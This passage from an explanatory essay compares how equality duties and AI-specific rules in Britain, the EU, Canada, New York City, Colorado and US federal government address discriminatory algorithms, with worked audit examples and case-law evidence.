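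The EHRC is also using its strongest powers against DWP. In May 2024 it opened an investigation into whether the department had failed to make reasonable adjustments for people with a mental impairment in its health assessments, and it is carrying out a section 31 assessment of the related guidance. Neither covers the Advances model, but the EHRC could assess that model too and demand the details that the department blacked out when it released its fairness analysis.

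### A budget of £17.1 million

In February 2026 Mary-Ann Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, told MPs and peers that capacity was a bigger problem than a lack of powers (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions, and had not changed since. Stephenson called this a 35% cut, and the EHRC expected only a small increase in the next financial year. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the same hearing that it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

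There is no complete count of the AI systems that British public bodies use. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, which did not cover councils, 37% of 87 government bodies said they had deployed AI. The EHRC's sample implies that there are nearly 400 councils. If each used just one system that needed a review, each review cost £50,000, and the EHRC spent a tenth of its budget on this work, it could review 34 systems a year and would take more than 11 years to review one system at every council.

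That money also has to cover every other part of equality and human rights law. The EHRC's fund for race discrimination cases received 82 applications between November 2021 and January 2024 and supported 47. Claims about AI cost more than most. Ali-Adib, the EHRC solicitor, explains that these claims may need data scientists as witnesses and that employment tribunals do not award costs to the winner.

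The EHRC therefore tries to work through other regulators. In November 2024 it urged the police inspectorate to look into facial recognition, and the inspectorate's next programme included a study of new policing technology. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, is using the EHRC's guidance to review how it considers the equality impact of its own policies. The police inspectorate plans to use the guidance when writing its internal guidance on equality impact assessments.

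### The AI principles that never became a duty

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper on AI. Under it, existing regulators, rather than a new one, would apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. Regulators would follow these principles voluntarily at first, and the government expected to add a legal duty to have due regard to them later.

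The EHRC thought the principles put too little emphasis on equality and human rights. Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI* reports that the EHRC accepted the voluntary approach but was open to legislation, provided any new duty took account of existing ones such as those in the Equality Act. Fitting the two together was difficult because "fairness" in the white paper was broad, whereas section 149 of the Act has three defined aims and many years of case law. A regulator could have considered fairness to customers in general and wrongly assumed that it had also considered race and sex.

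The government asked regulators to explain their plans by the end of April 2024. According to Smulian's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*, the EHRC replied that it had received no extra money for the principles and had no plans to write guidance on them.

After winning the July 2024 election, Labour changed direction and promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, which would not have placed a duty on regulators. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that no such bill had appeared more than two years later. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

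MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights want to go much further. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published that month, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government's reply was due on 14 November but had not arrived when campaigners complained to the prime minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

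### The duty to consider growth

While the AI duty stalled, many regulators were already bound by section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, which requires them to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth, and to act only when action is needed and proportionate. The government extended this growth duty to Ofcom and the energy and water regulators in 2024. Its guidance says the duty does not excuse firms that break the rules.

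Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, argue that regulation builds up because ministers are under constant pressure to regulate while businesses, consumers and public services bear the cost. They cite surveys in which the smallest firms spend about 18 times as long per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. They want the government to measure the full cost of regulation and at least stop it from growing.

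The growth duty and the equality duty can conflict. Suppose the financial regulator considers making 50 lenders test their mortgage software at £30,000 each. It knows the tests would cost £1.5 million, but not how many people the software treats unfairly, because nobody has tested it. If it compared a known cost with an unknown benefit, it would tend to leave lenders alone. The obligation to make enquiries, which the judges found in section 149, partly solves this, because the regulator could test a few lenders before deciding about the rest.

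William Malcolm of the ICO told the committee that growth and protection need not conflict, because regulators can advise developers early and still act against harm. That is plausible for a firm that wants advice, but it does not settle what a regulator should do when a lender's most profitable model also produces the most unequal outcomes.

### Equality bodies in the European Union

In 2024 the EU adopted two directives on equality bodies, which member states must write into national law by June 2026. Each state must give its equality body independence, powers to look into possible discrimination, the right to take part in court cases, and enough staff, money and technical resources to do its work. According to the preambles, these resources should let the bodies assess whether automated systems comply with discrimination law. The directives do not set a minimum budget, so a government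 could argue that a small one is enough. They do not apply in Great Britain, where the EHRC has no comparable guarantee of funding.

Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, the power to request the records that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems. If a body cannot tell from the records whether a system has broken the law, it can ask the authority that supervises AI products to organise a technical test.

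The EHRC can demand documents only during a formal inquiry, investigation or assessment, and only if the documents already exist. No general British law requires a supplier to record how often its software makes mistakes with women or with Black people. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, an EU equality body should have more records to examine. It will still need someone who can interpret them, and it won't have the same records for software outside the high-risk categories.

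### What states owe under human rights law

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments have positive obligations, meaning they must sometimes protect people from each other as well as refrain from harming them. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a private company had monitored an employee's messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania because Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy.

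The same reasoning could apply to a state that let private companies use discriminatory software and gave victims no effective way to complain. The claimant would not need to show that the state had used the software. But states have wide discretion over how to protect people, and Britain would point to the Equality Act, the ICO and the courts as protection it already provides. No ruling appears to have found a state in breach for failing to regulate a biased algorithm.

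A newer treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals with AI directly. The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the human rights convention, opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must take measures to ensure that AI use respects equality, and must have ways to manage risks and oversee compliance. The treaty covers public authorities and firms acting for them. Each country can choose to apply the treaty's rules to other private firms or to address the risks in some other way.

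Britain signed the treaty at once but has not ratified it, and the joint committee wants an AI bill to give it full effect. Ratification alone might change little. Stephenson said she understood that the treaty gathers existing standards and creates no new regulatory powers, and Malcolm said it would not materially change the ICO's powers.

### Can a duty on regulators reach private AI?

A private bank normally does not owe the public sector equality duty, but the regulator that supervises it does. If that regulator made every lender test its scoring software, it could protect millions of customers without any of them having to sue. The regulator also knows more than customers do, and the ICO told the joint committee that new powers will let it require a technical report from a third party at the company's expense. A charity could bring a judicial review of a regulator that had ignored its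 duty, but it would usually need a customer harmed by the software to challenge the bank itself.

The objection is that this only moves the discretion to the regulator. Section 149 lets a police force keep a biased system after proper consideration, and it equally lets a regulator leave biased systems alone after proper consideration. If a judicial review succeeded, the court would usually make the regulator think again rather than order it to act, and the bank would keep using its system in the meantime.

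There is some evidence for the objection. Financial regulators have owed the equality duty for years, but BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the government, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI. This shows that the duty has not made regulators quick to act, but not that anyone broke section 149, because the MPs were concerned with risks to consumers and the financial system rather than equality in particular.

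A duty to consider a problem also cannot give a regulator a power it lacks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before companies release them or block their release. Stephenson and Malcolm confirmed that neither of their organisations can veto a product.

Some activities have no specialist regulator to carry the duty. Stephenson contrasted healthcare, where the EHRC can work with well-established regulators, with social security. She said HMRC, the tax authority, had tried to stop child benefit for people it thought had left the country, but in 63% of those cases they had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come back by a route the data did not cover, such as the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland.

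The objection is right about results, but it understates the value of information. If the financial regulator has to ask lenders for refusal rates before it decides what to do, there will be figures, which the woman in the slow queue did not have. A lender that knows its regulator has seen a large gap may also close it without an order. Neither effect is likely if the regulator can meet the duty with a paragraph in an impact assessment, and *Bridges* is the only leading case in which judges have closely examined what enquiries a public body made about an algorithm. That body was a police force that ran the software itself, and a court might ask less of a regulator that only supervises firms running such software.

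## What happens when a duty is written specifically for AI?

Section 149 doesn't mention software, so it took a lawsuit to establish that a police force had to test its cameras for bias. Some governments have written duties specifically for AI, which set out in advance who must check a system, when, and what they must publish. Edwards and Veale (2018) made an early case for such rules in *Enslaving the Algorithm*. They argued that few people use their right to see the data an organisation holds on them, and that impact assessments, which an organisation carries out before it uses a system, should get more attention alongside individual rights.

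### Whom Canada's directive covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It is an instruction to departments from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, rather than an act of Parliament. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays many benefits, is exempt because of the law that set it up. The directive also doesn't cover provinces, cities or private companies. A bill to regulate private companies' AI lapsed in January 2025.

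The directive applies when a system makes, or helps an official make, a decision that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, so a department cannot avoid it by leaving the final decision to an official. The guide's examples include estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent and using facial recognition to pick people for extra scrutiny. In Canada, the directive would therefore cover DWP's Advances model, even though an employee decides every request that the model refers.

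The directive covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, or have significantly changed since. Canada's Custody Rating Scale and the tools in Ewert's case date from before then, so the directive does not require the prison service to assess them unless it has significantly changed them. Newer systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the current version, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

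### The scored questionnaire

A department must first answer the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk points, as a percentage of 169, place the system in one of four impact levels. A department that scores at least 80% on safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk points.

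Suppose a Canadian department ran the invented council's fraud software and scored 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the software in Level III. It would stay there if the department scored 61 points for safeguards, but 62 points would pass the 80% mark, reducing the risk score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moving the software down to Level II.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches different requirements to each level. The main ones in the 2023 text are:

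| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who can make the final decision | Software | Software | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Who approves the launch | No special approval | No special approval | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

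With one extra point for safeguards, the department would therefore no longer need a person to make the final decision. Requiring less from a careful department makes some sense, but the reduction could remove one of the strongest safeguards.

The instructions also tell a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. On a risk question, an unknown risk then gets the same score as the lowest risk. South Wales Police's 2017 assessment had much the same flaw. Expert reviewers at Level II and above are supposed to catch wrong answers, but a department that underestimates its risks may end up in Level I, where nobody reviews its answers.

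Other parts of the directive apply at every level and expressly require more than section 149 does. Before launch, a department must have processes for testing its data and model for unintended bias, and after launch it must monitor the results on a schedule. If the department uses a supplier's proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it, with safeguards against disclosure. South Wales Police does not seem to have asked NEC for either right.

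### Who checks in Canada

The department chooses its own reviewers and may pay them. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent education, and must declare conflicts of interest. They begin by checking the questionnaire, because a wrong answer could assign the system to the wrong level. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. If the department rejects a recommendation, it should publish its reasons, according to the guide.

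Officials at the Treasury Board's secretariat oversee compliance, and the Board can impose administrative penalties. The directive creates no independent regulator. It entitles people to be told of any way to challenge the decision in their own case, but gives them no way to complain that a department never did an assessment.

People outside government cannot easily tell how often that happens. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments. The World Privacy Forum (2024) found 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. In 2025, a Treasury Board official told the Canadian Press that the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI (Global News, 2025).

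The government published its first AI register that November. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. Comparing 22 assessments with 409 systems would be unfair, because only 39%, about 160, were in production. Many of the rest were experiments, which the directive does not cover. The paper also classes 86% of the systems as internal, such as chatbots that help staff search documents, although a tool that helps an officer judge an application can be internal too.

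It is better to compare the 22 assessments with the 21% of entries, about 88 systems, that record the use of personal information. If half of those systems supported decisions about people, there should be about 44 assessments. But another 24% of entries do not specify their data, and the register includes bodies outside the directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency. The count of 22 is also older than the register. Departments have probably left some assessments undone or unpublished, but these figures do not show how many.

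The register may also miss the systems that matter most here. According to the OECD, officials compiled it partly from published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. A system that its department had never assessed and nobody had asked about could be missing from both lists. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa argued that the public should be able to get from an entry to related documents, such as the system's assessment.

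### What a published assessment tells the people affected

Canada's immigration department has followed the directive for one of its most contested systems, which sorts visitor visa applications by risk. It published its assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The documents stress transparency and procedural safeguards, but applicants still could not tell how officials had judged them and pieced together theories from one another's results. The study also found that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting, which had large effects on applicants and their families.

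Reddit users are not a representative sample, since people with a puzzling refusal have more reason to post than people who got their visa. But the questionnaire's omission of waiting matters, because delay was also the main harm in the invented council's queue, and a questionnaire can only score the harms it includes.

The same department has used another tool, Chinook, since 2018. It condenses application files into simplified views so that officers can decide faster, and lawyers have complained that the refusals read like templates. The department says Chinook is not AI but a tool based on Microsoft Excel. This should not matter under the directive, which covers any technology that assists an official's judgment. The scope guide lists summarising a client's information for an officer as an example. But because Chinook dates from before April 2020, the department would have to assess it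 only after a significant change.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and recruitment agencies, most of which would not owe Britain's equality duty. Since July 2023, they may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

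The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group. If software selects 120 of 400 men for interview (30%) and 105 of 500 women (21%), the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.7. Federal guidelines from 1978 used 0.8 as a warning level for discrimination in hiring, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

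The city's rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. This invented example shows why the combination matters:

| Group | Considered | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Black men | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.5 |
| White women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.0 |

The software selects 30% of men, 30% of women, 30% of white candidates and 30% of Black candidates. An audit by sex alone or by race alone would give a perfect ratio of 1, but Black men and white women are half as likely to be selected as white men and Black women.

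The ratio can also make a gap look small if the favourable outcome is common. The invented council pays 87% of women and 94.5% of men without a check, which gives women a ratio of 0.92. That is close to parity, although the software selects women for checks more than twice as often as men. Selection rates also don't show whether the software picks the right people. The law does not require auditors to look at age or disability.

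*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also use pooled data from several employers that use the same product, so the published ratio may give little information about any one employer's applicants.

### Why so few employers published an audit

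For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a similar count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this test, and one that thinks it doesn't will publish nothing. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing doesn't use such software, uses it lightly, or is ignoring the law. The study called the result "null compliance" for this reason.

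Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio of 0.5 would help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, whereas an employer that published nothing would risk a small fine. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, and until recently it did little. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and compliance checks. The department had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years.

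Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Better inspections would catch employers that use a covered tool without an audit, but would do less about those that have arranged their hiring so that the software never counts as decisive.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado tried a more demanding duty in its AI act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The act required companies that developed or used AI for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and similar matters to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Such discrimination included unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment.

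A company that used such a system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system every year, tell people about it, and let them correct mistakes and appeal. If it did these things, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. A company that found its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce the act.

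Reasonable care is familiar from accident law, where American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. On the invented council's figures, testing and repairing the software would cost £30,000 and prevent £90,000 of harm. Reasonable care would probably have required a company in that position to make the repair, however unlikely anyone was to sue, whereas due regard would let the company consider the repair and decline.

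No company ever had to comply with the act. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June after businesses complained about the cost. In December 2025 President Trump criticised it by name in an executive order, arguing that having to avoid unequal effects might force AI models to give false answers. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit on xAI's side. The federal government had already objected to disparate-impact law, and it was now making the same objection to a state's act.

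In May 2026 Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law appears to drop both the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It focuses on telling people when automated technology helps make a decision about them, explaining unfavorable decisions, and letting people correct their data and request human review. Those are rights for individuals to use after a decision, and Edwards and Veale had warned that few people would use rights like these. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the attorney general has lost the chance to see a company's own findings.

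### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life and health insurance. It does not apply to an ordinary private employer, even one that uses high-risk hiring software, although that employer has other duties under the Act. New York's law covers employers but not lenders or insurers.

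An assessment must describe:

- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often
- which kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, using a template, and update the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier. That saves work, but the laboratory tests of police cameras show that the same software can be fair at one setting and unfair at another, so a supplier's general assessment may miss the risks of a particular use.

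The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires public bodies to enter high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Entries from police and migration authorities are not public. Enforcement of the duty is weak in one respect, because Article 27 is not among the provisions whose breach carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Each member state therefore has to set its own penalties, and can decide whether to fine public bodies at all.

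Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June, after pressure from industry and doubts that the EU could issue its guidance in time, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The member states' governments adopted it on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Rules for systems that the Act lists by use, such as welfare, hiring and policing, now start on 2 December 2027. Article 27 mainly concerns these systems. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

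Police use of live facial recognition is an exception. The Act has restricted it since February 2025, allowing it only for a few purposes and only after the police have completed an assessment under Article 27.

ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a civil liberties group, points out that systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless someone substantially modifies them, so suppliers may hurry to release products that do not comply. The original Act required suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if the systems were not modified, which limits the loophole for welfare agencies and police forces. Canada's directive has a similar exemption for old systems but no end date.

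EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amendments weaken accountability and make the Act harder to enforce. But one change may help. The original Act let suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when strictly necessary. The amendments extend that permission to the organisations that use the systems, which will make it harder for a welfare agency to argue that it cannot test for racial bias because it is not allowed to handle the data.

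### Rules that governments set for themselves

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe their algorithms. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. Public bodies use it to record who is responsible for the tool, how it contributes to decisions, what data it uses, what could go wrong and which impact assessments they have done. The government made it compulsory for departments in February 2024 and later for other central bodies that serve the public. Police forces and councils, including the invented one, don't have to complete it.

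The standard rests on government policy, and a department that breaks it faces no legal penalty. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published by that January. About as many bodies had reported using AI in the National Audit Office's 2023 survey, many of them for more than one purpose. DWP published its record of the Advances model in December 2025, more than four years after it began using the model.

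American federal agencies have had stricter instructions. In March 2024 President Biden's budget office, which oversees the agencies, told them to test any AI that affected people's rights and to look for unequal effects by race, sex and other characteristics. They had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using a system if they could not lower its risks to an acceptable level. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply.

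The Trump administration replaced these instructions in April 2025 with a memo on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment that covers civil rights, monitor the results, train staff, and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to meet these minimum practices and must stop using any system that does not. The memo drops the separate requirement to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

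An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices, but must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. The budget office is the main check on the agencies, and the memo gives nobody outside government a right to sue over a missing assessment. But Congress requires agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI. The first inventory under the Biden rules listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. An inventory shows which systems an agency has put in that class, but not whether the tests were adequate.

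### After the assessment finds a gap

Most of these rules would require the invented council to record its measured gap of 13% against 5.5%, but few would require it to do anything more.

| Rule | What the council would have to do about the gap | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Plan safeguards and keep monitoring | Applies to about 97 federal bodies |
| Local Law 144 | Publish the ratios | Applies since July 2023 |
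| Colorado's 2024 act | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and report any it found | Replaced before it took effect |
| Article 27 | State what it will do if the risk materialises | Mostly applies from December 2027 |
| UK transparency standard | Describe the risk and any safeguards | Applies to central government only |
| US federal rules of 2024 | Reduce harmful disparities, or stop if the risk stays too high | Replaced in April 2025 |
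| US federal rules of 2025 | Complete the minimum practices, or stop | Agencies had until April 2026 |

Among the rules that apply now, Canada's directive comes closest to requiring a repair. It lists "negative outcomes are reduced, when encountered" as an expected result, but not as something a department must do, and it sets no limit on how large a gap may be. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and this applies whatever the tests show. That may not help much if the person sees only the claims the software has picked out.

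Other articles of the EU's Act go further than Article 27 and require action. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases in their training data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. An organisation using a system must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the system endangers fundamental rights. The police chiefs who kept the biased setting on the Police National Database would have had difficulty reconciling their decision with a rule like that. Much will depend on who decides whether a gap is large enough to count as a danger, and at first the organisation using the system will decide.

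Under the American federal rules, too, whether an agency must stop using a system can depend on paperwork. The 2025 memo requires an agency to switch off a system if it has skipped the impact assessment. If the agency completes the assessment, finds a gap, records it and carries on monitoring, it has met the minimum practices and can keep the system running. The 2024 version required the agency to ask whether the gap was harmful and, if so, reduce it.

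Both American rules that required action on unequal effects disappeared within two years, one before it took effect. A rule that requires fixing unequal effects forces its drafters or a court to decide which gaps are unacceptable, and opponents can then argue that closing them means treating people differently by race or sex. A rule that requires only a published assessment avoids this argument. Politics also explains part of the difference, since the Trump administration opposed both American rules and no Canadian government has tried to abolish the directive.

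## Do equality duties change outcomes, or only paperwork?

Most duties written for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but there is evidence on older equality duties. Lawyers have counted the court cases, and social scientists have compared workforces, wages and housing plans before and after a duty took effect.

### The record in court

Neckles counted 136 judgments in England on the race and disability duties, including section 149 after it replaced them, up to the end of July 2014. Claimants won 45 (33%). They won 37 of the 104 cases in the High Court and tribunals, eight of the 28 in the Court of Appeal, and none of the four that went higher.

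In the High Court, claimants won nine of 19 cases in 2012 and one of 14 in 2013. Claimants who relied on race and disability together won 13 of 20, compared with eight of 34 on race alone and 16 of 50 on disability alone. The combined claims may have done better because an authority that overlooked several groups had often done no assessment at all, which is easy to prove, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

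Claimants' win rate also leaves out disputes that ended before judgment. In the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* (2015), Louise Whitfield, a solicitor who brings such cases, reports that authorities had begun to settle claims that would have won at trial a few years earlier. If authorities with the weakest defences settle, judges see mostly the cases that authorities expect to win. A fall in claimants' win rate could therefore mean that the duty was working better, or that authorities had learned to write assessments that satisfy judges.

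In *Hotak* (2015), a group of homelessness appeals, the Supreme Court considered whether the equality duty adds anything to other law. Lord Neuberger accepted that a conscientious housing officer who had never heard of the duty would often comply with it. But he said there would undoubtedly be cases in which a decision was unlawful only because of the duty. He also warned that the courts' language about rigour and open minds could turn into "formulaic and high-minded mantras" in official letters.

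In *Griffiths* (2013), a claim under the equality duty succeeded when discrimination claims failed. The Justice Secretary provided so few supervised hostels for women leaving prison that many had to live far from their families. The High Court rejected the women's discrimination claims but found a breach of section 149, because the government had done nothing to consider the problem for five years. In 2017 the Supreme Court held, in the same litigation, that the arrangements did discriminate against women unless the government could justify them.

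A case about an exam for family doctors is a closer parallel to an algorithm, because the exam was in regular use and candidates from ethnic minorities were known to be far less likely to pass it than white candidates. The claim failed in 2014 because the judge decided that the examiners were doing enough about the gap. But he said that a body that identified a need to address such a gap and then did nothing would not be having due regard to that need. On that reasoning, a department that kept finding the same bias in its fraud model and never retrained it would be in breach.

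### What a successful claimant gets

A judge who finds a breach can cancel (quash) the decision, so that the authority has to decide again, or declare that the authority broke the law and leave the decision in place. In a 2012 case about university tuition fees, the court declared the breach but left the new fees in place because cancelling them would have been out of proportion to the breach.

Since April 2015 judges have had to refuse any remedy, even a declaration, if it is highly likely that the result for the claimant would have been much the same without the breach. They can make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

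Later that year, the judge in *Hawke*, a claim against the Justice Secretary, found a breach of section 149 and planned to declare it, but had to dismiss the whole claim because of the new rule, according to an extract published by the Legal Action Group. The claimants' barrister protested that this would "emasculate" the duty. The judge answered that Parliament could have exempted section 149 but had not. He suggested that the rule's exception might apply if an authority persistently ignored the duty, or if the EHRC brought the case.

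This rule could work against someone like Bridges, because South Wales Police would probably still have scanned his face in Cardiff and deleted the data even if it had tested its software thoroughly. The question did not arise in his case because both sides agreed that the court should make a declaration. The woman in the slow queue might do better. If the council never measured the gap, it will struggle to convince a judge that it would very probably have kept the earnings variable anyway.

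### What happened after Bracking

The claimants in *Bracking*, the case that supplied the principles used in *Bridges*, won in November 2013, when the Court of Appeal quashed the government's decision to close the Independent Living Fund. The fund paid for personal assistants and other help so that about 18,000 severely disabled people could live independently. Typical payments were £450 to £500 a week.

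The High Court's *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2014) records that officials then reread the responses to an earlier consultation and gave a new minister direct quotations from people who used the fund. They considered studying 15 to 20 users in detail, but dropped the idea because it would take three to four months and might reveal little new. They told the minister that most users would probably have their funding reduced or changed, and that some users expected severe effects. On 6 March 2014 he decided to close the fund.

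Two users of the Independent Living Fund, Gabriel Pepper and John Aspinall, argued that the minister still did not know enough. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected the government's argument that a minister need only reasonably believe he has enough information. She held that the court decides whether the information was adequate. But she found that the minister's information was adequate, even though nobody had estimated how many people would lose their independence. *Independent Living Fund closure* (Pring, 2014) reports her conclusion that the minister knew many would. She dismissed the claim on 8 December, and the fund closed on 30 June 2015, three months later than first planned.

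Whitfield concluded that a public body that properly considers a devastating outcome is "off the hook". The claimants' win in 2013 led to a three-month delay and ensured that the minister understood what he was doing.

An authority that had no figures for its software probably could not rely on the case. Nobody could be sure in 2014 what care each council would provide after the fund closed, but the hypothetical council can run its fraud software on last year's claims and count the results. Once it has the figures, though, it is as free as the minister was to carry on.

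### Fair employment in Northern Ireland

The best evidence that a positive duty can change outcomes comes from Northern Ireland. Catholics there once had two to three times the unemployment rate of Protestants, and the two groups often worked for different firms. A 1976 law banned discrimination but required little else. In 1989 Parliament added a duty on employers to monitor their workforces and correct imbalances.

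*Affirmative Action without Quotas in Northern Ireland*, by McCrudden, Muttarak and colleagues, describes how the system works. Employers report the religious make-up of their staff every year, and the figures are published with each employer's name. Employers must check whether both communities have fair participation, given the qualified people available locally, and act if they do not. The enforcement body, originally the Fair Employment Commission, negotiates agreements with employers that fall short. These typically include numerical goals, a timetable and wider advertising of jobs, but the law does not allow quotas. About two-thirds of the agreements were voluntary, and the commission could impose a legally binding one on an employer that refused.

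*Does affirmative action work?* (Muttarak, Hamill and colleagues, 2013) analysed the returns from 1990 to 2005 using fixed effects models, which compare each employer with itself over time so that permanent differences between employers do not distort the result. Under-represented groups gained more at employers with agreements than at those without, but only in some industries and in medium-sized firms.

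McCrudden and colleagues found that voluntary agreements had statistically significant effects for both Catholics and Protestants, including in professional and managerial jobs, but legally enforceable agreements did not. They also found that discrimination cases individuals brought to a tribunal had no lasting effect on the employers concerned. This is about as close as research has come to comparing a ban with a positive duty in the same labour market. McCrudden and colleagues do not report how large the effects were.

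The study has other limits. The commission chose employers with unbalanced workforces, some of which might have become more balanced anyway. Employers that signed voluntarily may already have wanted to change. Employers without agreements also became more mixed, which the study attributes partly to the example set by those with agreements. The 1998 peace agreement may also have contributed, and there was no similar region without the law for comparison.

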